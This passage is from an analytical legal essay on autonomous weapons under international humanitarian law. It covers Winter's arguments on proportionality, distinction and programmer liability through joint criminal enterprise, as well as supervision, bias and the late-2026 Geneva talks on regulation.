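Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify the target, limit civilian harm and give warning. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

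A commander can take many of the required precautions before launching an autonomous weapon, such as comparing targets, choosing a smaller warhead or sending a warning. The article doesn't require a person to carry out every step, and a machine will sometimes do better. For example, a drone can circle a building for an hour to see who goes in, at little risk to the side that sent it.

A drone could broadcast a warning in the local language, but residents may not hear it or may have nowhere to go, and those who stay are still civilians. Software that treated a building as empty because it had issued a warning would underestimate the harm, perhaps badly.

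The duty to cancel an attack is the most demanding. Suppose the drone in the worked example is on its way to the launcher when four more civilians arrive. The expected harm is now 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 lives, more than the gain of 6 even without double weighting, so the drone must cancel the attack. To do so, it has to notice the newcomers, recognise them as civilians and repeat the calculation. It must also notice changes in the military gain, such as when the crew abandons a broken launcher.

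An autonomous weapon that could weigh civilian harm against military gain and take the required precautions would protect civilians better than an artillery shell, which nobody can recall once it is fired. Without those abilities, it would protect them less well than a remotely piloted drone, whose pilot can look again before firing. The commander also can't intervene if jamming has cut the radio link to the autonomous weapon.

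Article 57 does not specify to whom the change must become "apparent". If only the commander's knowledge counted, an army would be responsible for less whenever it lost contact with its weapons. The same article requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, which is a good reason to reject that reading. An army that expects to lose contact should send a weapon that can recognise such changes and stop by itself, or keep its weapons away from places where such changes are likely.

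### The "yes" of 2018 and the "no" of 2020

In 2018, Winter gave a tentative "yes" to the question of whether autonomous weapons could comply with proportionality. Two years later, he concluded that they could not comply with distinction. The two conclusions are consistent because the first depended on weapons being able to comply with distinction, which the 2018 article called a prerequisite of any proportionality assessment and left for another article. A weapon that can't identify civilians can't estimate how many of them it will kill.

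The reasoning behind the answers is harder to reconcile. In 2018 Winter argued that a machine without judgement could comply by applying judgements that people had made beforehand. In 2020 he treated the same lack of judgement as decisive on distinction, although people can settle some of those questions in advance too, for instance by sending the weapon only where there are no civilians. The most likely way to reconcile the two arguments is to separate values from facts. People can decide months ahead how much a civilian life should count, but they can't know then whether a particular soldier will try to surrender. Proportionality also depends on facts that people can't know in advance, so on this reading the 2018 article dealt with the easier part of the problem.

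According to Newcastle Law School, Winter told the House of Lords committee in 2023, a year after his article on the principles of IHL, that AI lacked the reasoning to assess acceptable collateral damage or tell combatants from non-combatants. This may be consistent with his earlier view, since he had only ever thought that machines could apply such assessments once people had made them. But his written evidence to the committee also stressed the need for "meaningful human control", and it is hard to see how a weapon that relies on preset calculations while out of radio contact would meet that standard.

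## Who should answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes, and how should such weapons be regulated?

However good the software becomes, some strikes by autonomous weapons will unlawfully kill civilians. A court can't punish the weapon. If no person is criminally liable either, there is a responsibility gap, and people who use these weapons carelessly have little to fear. In his 2021 article, Winter argued that courts could fill part of this gap by convicting the people who write the software.

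Often a commander or operator is clearly responsible for a crime committed with an autonomous weapon. A commander who orders an attack on civilians is guilty whether soldiers carry it out with rifles or with an autonomous drone. An operator who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it can't tell civilians from combatants, has launched an indiscriminate attack. Responsibility is harder to assign when the weapon does something that neither the commander nor the operator chose. Winter reasons that programmers gain influence over each strike as soldiers and commanders lose it, and that responsibility should shift to programmers accordingly.

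### Why the usual charges rarely fit

Winter first considers three established ways to convict a programmer. Direct perpetration would cover someone who deliberately altered the code so that the weapon mistook civilians for combatants. Perpetration through another person would cover a programmer who did this and left an unsuspecting soldier to use the weapon. Winter expects both to be rare, because programmers have little to gain from such sabotage and their colleagues would probably notice it.

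The third is aiding and abetting. Winter rejects other scholars' comparison of developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas that the Nazis used in their death camps. He relies on the 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The judges described aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime, and someone who writes targeting software years before a war has no particular crime in mind.

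Winter dismisses aiding and abetting too quickly. The ICTY's appeal judges abandoned the "specifically directed" requirement in 2014. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. But under customary law, knowing that one is assisting the crime may be enough. A programmer who keeps updating a weapon's software after learning that the army uses it to massacre villagers could be guilty on that basis. Winter is still right about programmers who don't know of any crime.

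### Joint criminal enterprise

Winter's alternative is joint criminal enterprise (JCE), a doctrine the ICTY developed in the Tadić case for crimes that groups commit together. It has three forms. In JCE I, the members share a criminal plan and the crime is part of it. JCE II covers concentration camps and similar systems of ill-treatment. In JCE III, a member of a shared criminal plan is also liable for a further crime that was a foreseeable result of the plan. The judges used JCE III to convict Tadić of killing five men in a village that his armed group had attacked to drive out non-Serbs. Nobody had proved that he shot any of the five.

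Winter divides JCE III into five criteria. To see how they work, suppose a government decides to drive a minority out of a border province. A programmer at a defence contractor, on loan to the defence ministry, writes the targeting software for armed drones that will frighten the villagers into leaving. The programmer knows about the plan, which is to fire on empty buildings, and supports it. But the drones also kill families who are slow to leave, and the officer in charge keeps sending the drones out.

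The first criterion is a common criminal purpose. The programmer, the ministry and the army share the purpose of expelling the population, which is a crime. The group needs no formal structure, and according to a decision of the international tribunal for Rwanda, its members need never have met. The second criterion is a crime outside the common purpose, committed by another member of the group. The killings meet this criterion if the prosecution can prove that they were crimes by the officer, who knew what the drones were doing and continued.

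Third, the further crime must be a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. The tribunals have held that if armed men force people from their homes, somebody may well die, and a reasonable person in the programmer's position would expect the same if armed drones did it. Fourth, the programmer must have been aware that this could happen. Test reports showing that the software mistook walking sticks for rifles would be strong evidence of that awareness. Finally, the programmer must have acted in furtherance of the purpose, which requires a significant contribution to the plan. Writing the software is enough, even though it is lawful in itself and another programmer could have done it.

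If the programmer had written only the drones' navigation code, the fourth criterion would be much harder to prove. Winter distinguishes "critical" functions, which can kill or injure, from other functions, and expects many cases against developers to fail for this reason.

He also divides developers by employer. Military programmers belong to the chain of command and are likely to know what an operation is for, so he would have courts presume that they could foresee violations. Contractors may work closely enough with an army to count as members of the group, but their knowledge varies so much that he proposes no presumption for them. He expects general commercial programmers to escape liability and would have courts presume that they did not foresee violations, since someone who wrote an energy-saving tool may have no idea that a foreign army later installed it in a weapon.

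A presumption against military programmers would be hard to defend in a criminal trial. The ICC's statute forbids judges to put the burden of proof on the accused. A military programmer may also know less about an operation than a contractor who sits in the planning meetings. Examining what each person knew, as Winter otherwise recommends, would be fairer.

Prosecutors would also need to find out who did what, which is difficult when thousands of people have contributed to a program, some of them while working on a different product. Winter suggests fitting weapons with recorders like the black boxes in aircraft, and requiring states and companies to keep lists of everyone who worked on the software. These are among his most useful proposals, because investigators would need such records whatever the charge. He doubts that states would adopt them without a joint agreement.

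### How much of the gap does this fill?

Winter concedes that the ICC does not accept JCE III and that its place in customary law is disputed. This is a serious practical weakness because the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda have closed and the ICC is the only permanent international court for these crimes. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, add that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia accepted JCE I and II but found that JCE III had not been part of customary law in the 1970s. Coco thinks few states are likely to have written the doctrine into their own laws.

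Even a court that accepted JCE III could seldom use it in the cases that prompted the article. The shared purpose must itself be criminal, and Winter says that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. Yet when he applies this requirement to military programmers, he describes their common purpose as preparing to fight enemy forces, which is lawful. Suppose an army defending its own territory uses a well-tested drone, and the drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier. There is no criminal plan, so there is no joint criminal enterprise, however foreseeable the mistake was. Winter set the usual charges aside because programmers seldom want to commit crimes, but that also makes them unlikely to join a criminal plan.

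The second criterion creates another problem because, as Winter acknowledges, the prosecution must first establish the guilt of whoever used the weapon. Coco, who cites Winter's article, likewise argues that JCE III can't apply to crimes attributable only to a machine, because no human committed the further crime. The doctrine can extend guilt to a programmer only when someone else is already guilty, so it can't fill a responsibility gap, in which no one would otherwise be guilty.

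Winter also misdescribes one of his main cases, the 2006 appeal judgment against Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb politician. The judges rejected "co-perpetratorship", a theory based on joint control that the trial judges had used in place of joint criminal enterprise, but Winter writes that they rejected JCE I. In the same paragraph, the judges called joint criminal enterprise "firmly established in customary international law", words that Winter quotes two pages later. They then applied JCE I to crimes within the shared plan and JCE III to the killings outside it. The error matters because JCE I would fit the programmer in the example quite well. Someone who shares the aim of expelling the villagers, and writes software for that purpose, can be guilty of the expulsion itself.

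Critics have long complained that JCE III makes people guilty by association, because they can be convicted of serious crimes they only foresaw. One critic, Mohamed Badar, finds it perverse that aiding and abetting requires more knowledge than JCE III. Winter replies that aiding and abetting should be harder to prove because it is more serious, but the tribunals generally regarded aiders and abettors as less culpable than members of a joint criminal enterprise, whom they treated as perpetrators. Winter also replies that international courts convict too few people, citing the ICC's ten convictions at the time. Having few convictions is a good reason to prosecute more of the guilty, but it doesn't justify requiring less proof of guilt.

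Winter is also too confident that autonomous weapons will behave predictably. His evidence is that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and had a "conservative" style. But a program can win reliably with moves nobody expects. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in one of their 2016 games, it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake. Winter's better argument is that the case law requires programmers to foresee only the kind of crime, not the particular victim. But he considers violations foreseeable largely because machines lack judgement. As their judgement improves, a programmer charged over a rare failure will find it easier to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

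### Accidents, and programmers as commanders

Heller argues that the responsibility gap already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime, so he thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they make such cases more common. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to Heller, the international lawyer Marta Bo agrees that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes, but argues that this does not have to remain so. She thinks armies too readily use the word "mistake" for systemic failures, such as poor training data, a rushed check and a commander who wanted more targets.

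Bo expects courts to focus more on failures to supervise, and on whether people took a risk they could foresee and understand. This approach would cover some lawful projects that JCE III leaves out, such as one where a company hid bad test results to win a contract. Bo also describes how pilots continued to take the blame for accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. This example supports Winter's interest in developers, but it is also a reason not to blame a programmer for a general's decision to use the weapon in the wrong place.

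Scharf and Bazzy would adapt two other doctrines. They write mainly about Israeli systems that recommend targets to people, rather than autonomous weapons. They propose treating such a system as a "digital subordinate", and everyone with authority over it, including developers and procurement officers, as its commanders. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about, so under their proposal a careless developer could be convicted without having foreseen the crimes.

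This would cover far more accidents than JCE III, but it stretches the idea of command a long way. Commanders answer for their subordinates because they have effective control over them and can stop or punish them. A developer usually loses that control when the army takes delivery of the weapon. Command responsibility also requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine can't do.

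Their second proposal is accessory liability, modelled on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on a village. Its advantage is that the ICC's own statute provides for it. But as Coco points out, that provision requires a group of people with a common criminal purpose, so, like JCE III, it does not cover the mistaken strike on the farmer. For such accidents, it may be more realistic to make the state pay compensation, which doesn't require a guilty individual. Winter's article leaves state responsibility aside.

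### From agreed limits to direct control

Winter's views on regulation have become stricter. In 2018 he thought that talks on a ban looked doomed and preferred agreed limits, including weights for civilian harm. In 2020 he thought applying the existing law was the most viable course. Given his conclusion on distinction, this would have worked much like a ban until machines acquired judgement.

By 2023 he was urging the House of Lords committee to insist on meaningful human control. Newcastle Law School credits his evidence with leading to the committee's recommendations on a clear definition, human control throughout a weapon's life, British leadership in international regulation, and keeping AI out of nuclear command. Because the committee heard many other witnesses, it is safer to say that it agreed with him than that his evidence led to the recommendations.

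Judging by the subtitle of his forthcoming chapter, Winter thinks British policy has since moved in the wrong direction. The government promised human control of weapons in 2017, but in 2022 it promised only human involvement appropriate to the context, which could mean much less.

In his July 2026 JURIST commentary, Winter endorsed five conditions that the chair of the GGE had set out in April. Under these conditions, states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, be able to anticipate and control their effects, prevent them from significantly changing their mission parameters, be able to deactivate them in time, and confine them to a defined area. Winter thought the conditions should have covered intervention in an attack more fully. He described a range of options, from a power to cancel or suspend an attack to direct human control at all times, and concluded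 that direct control with the power to intervene was the safest.

It is doubtful whether a weapon under constant direct control is still autonomous. Winter's definition covers a weapon that a person only watches and can stop, such as Phalanx. But if direct control means that a person must approve each strike, the weapon is in effect a remotely operated drone, even if it has an autonomous mode that nobody may switch on. Winter's safest option would then amount to a ban on using weapons autonomously, which is close to what he thought in 2018 states would never accept. He also writes of "human supervision throughout operation, coupled with the ability to intervene". This weaker requirement is more workable for missile defence, where there may be no time to approve each shot.

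Either version would prevent an army from using a weapon after jamming had cut its radio link. Many armies want autonomy for exactly that situation, so they would lose a lot. In return, a supervisor could notice a surrender or a school bus and call off the strike. The supervisor could also more often be held responsible, so there would be less need to look for a guilty programmer. But this works only if the supervisor has enough time and information to make a decision. Otherwise, like Bo's pilots, the supervisor would be blamed for something they couldn't control.

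### Does supervision cure bias?

Winter's main reason for strict supervision is that AI systems can reproduce the biases of their designers and training data. He cites a warning in a Palestinian submission to the GGE that a system might treat all men of military age as combatants. He also cites a document in which several states raised the issue of racial bias.

The risk is real, but supervision is a weak remedy. Bo quotes a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source told the magazine that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military has disputed the magazine's account of the system. If the source is right, a person approved every strike, but the check relied on the same assumption that the Palestinian submission warned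 about.

A supervisor with more time might catch an obvious error, but would still see only one case at a time. Bias usually becomes visible when someone compares error rates across many cases. Bo cites a study that did this for three facial recognition programs and found that they were more accurate for men than for women, and generally more accurate for people with lighter skin. An army could test a weapon the same way before using it, and refuse to field it if it mistook one group of civilians for fighters more often than another. Supervision would be a useful addition to such tests, mostly for catching errors the testers had not thought of.

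### The Geneva talks in late 2026

The GGE's three-year mandate led up to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. States were to discuss what could become the basis of a future agreement, according to Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in its bulletin *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states backed binding rules. The ICRC also pressed for action that week and warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

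Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block what most members want. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but there is now no realistic chance of that.

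Winter was pessimistic about a ban in 2018, and so far he has been right. His preferred alternative, a set of agreed limits, has made little more progress, and the five conditions he endorsed in July are still a non-binding proposal from the chair. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention without the objectors' consent, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China did not join either of those treaties and might not join this one.
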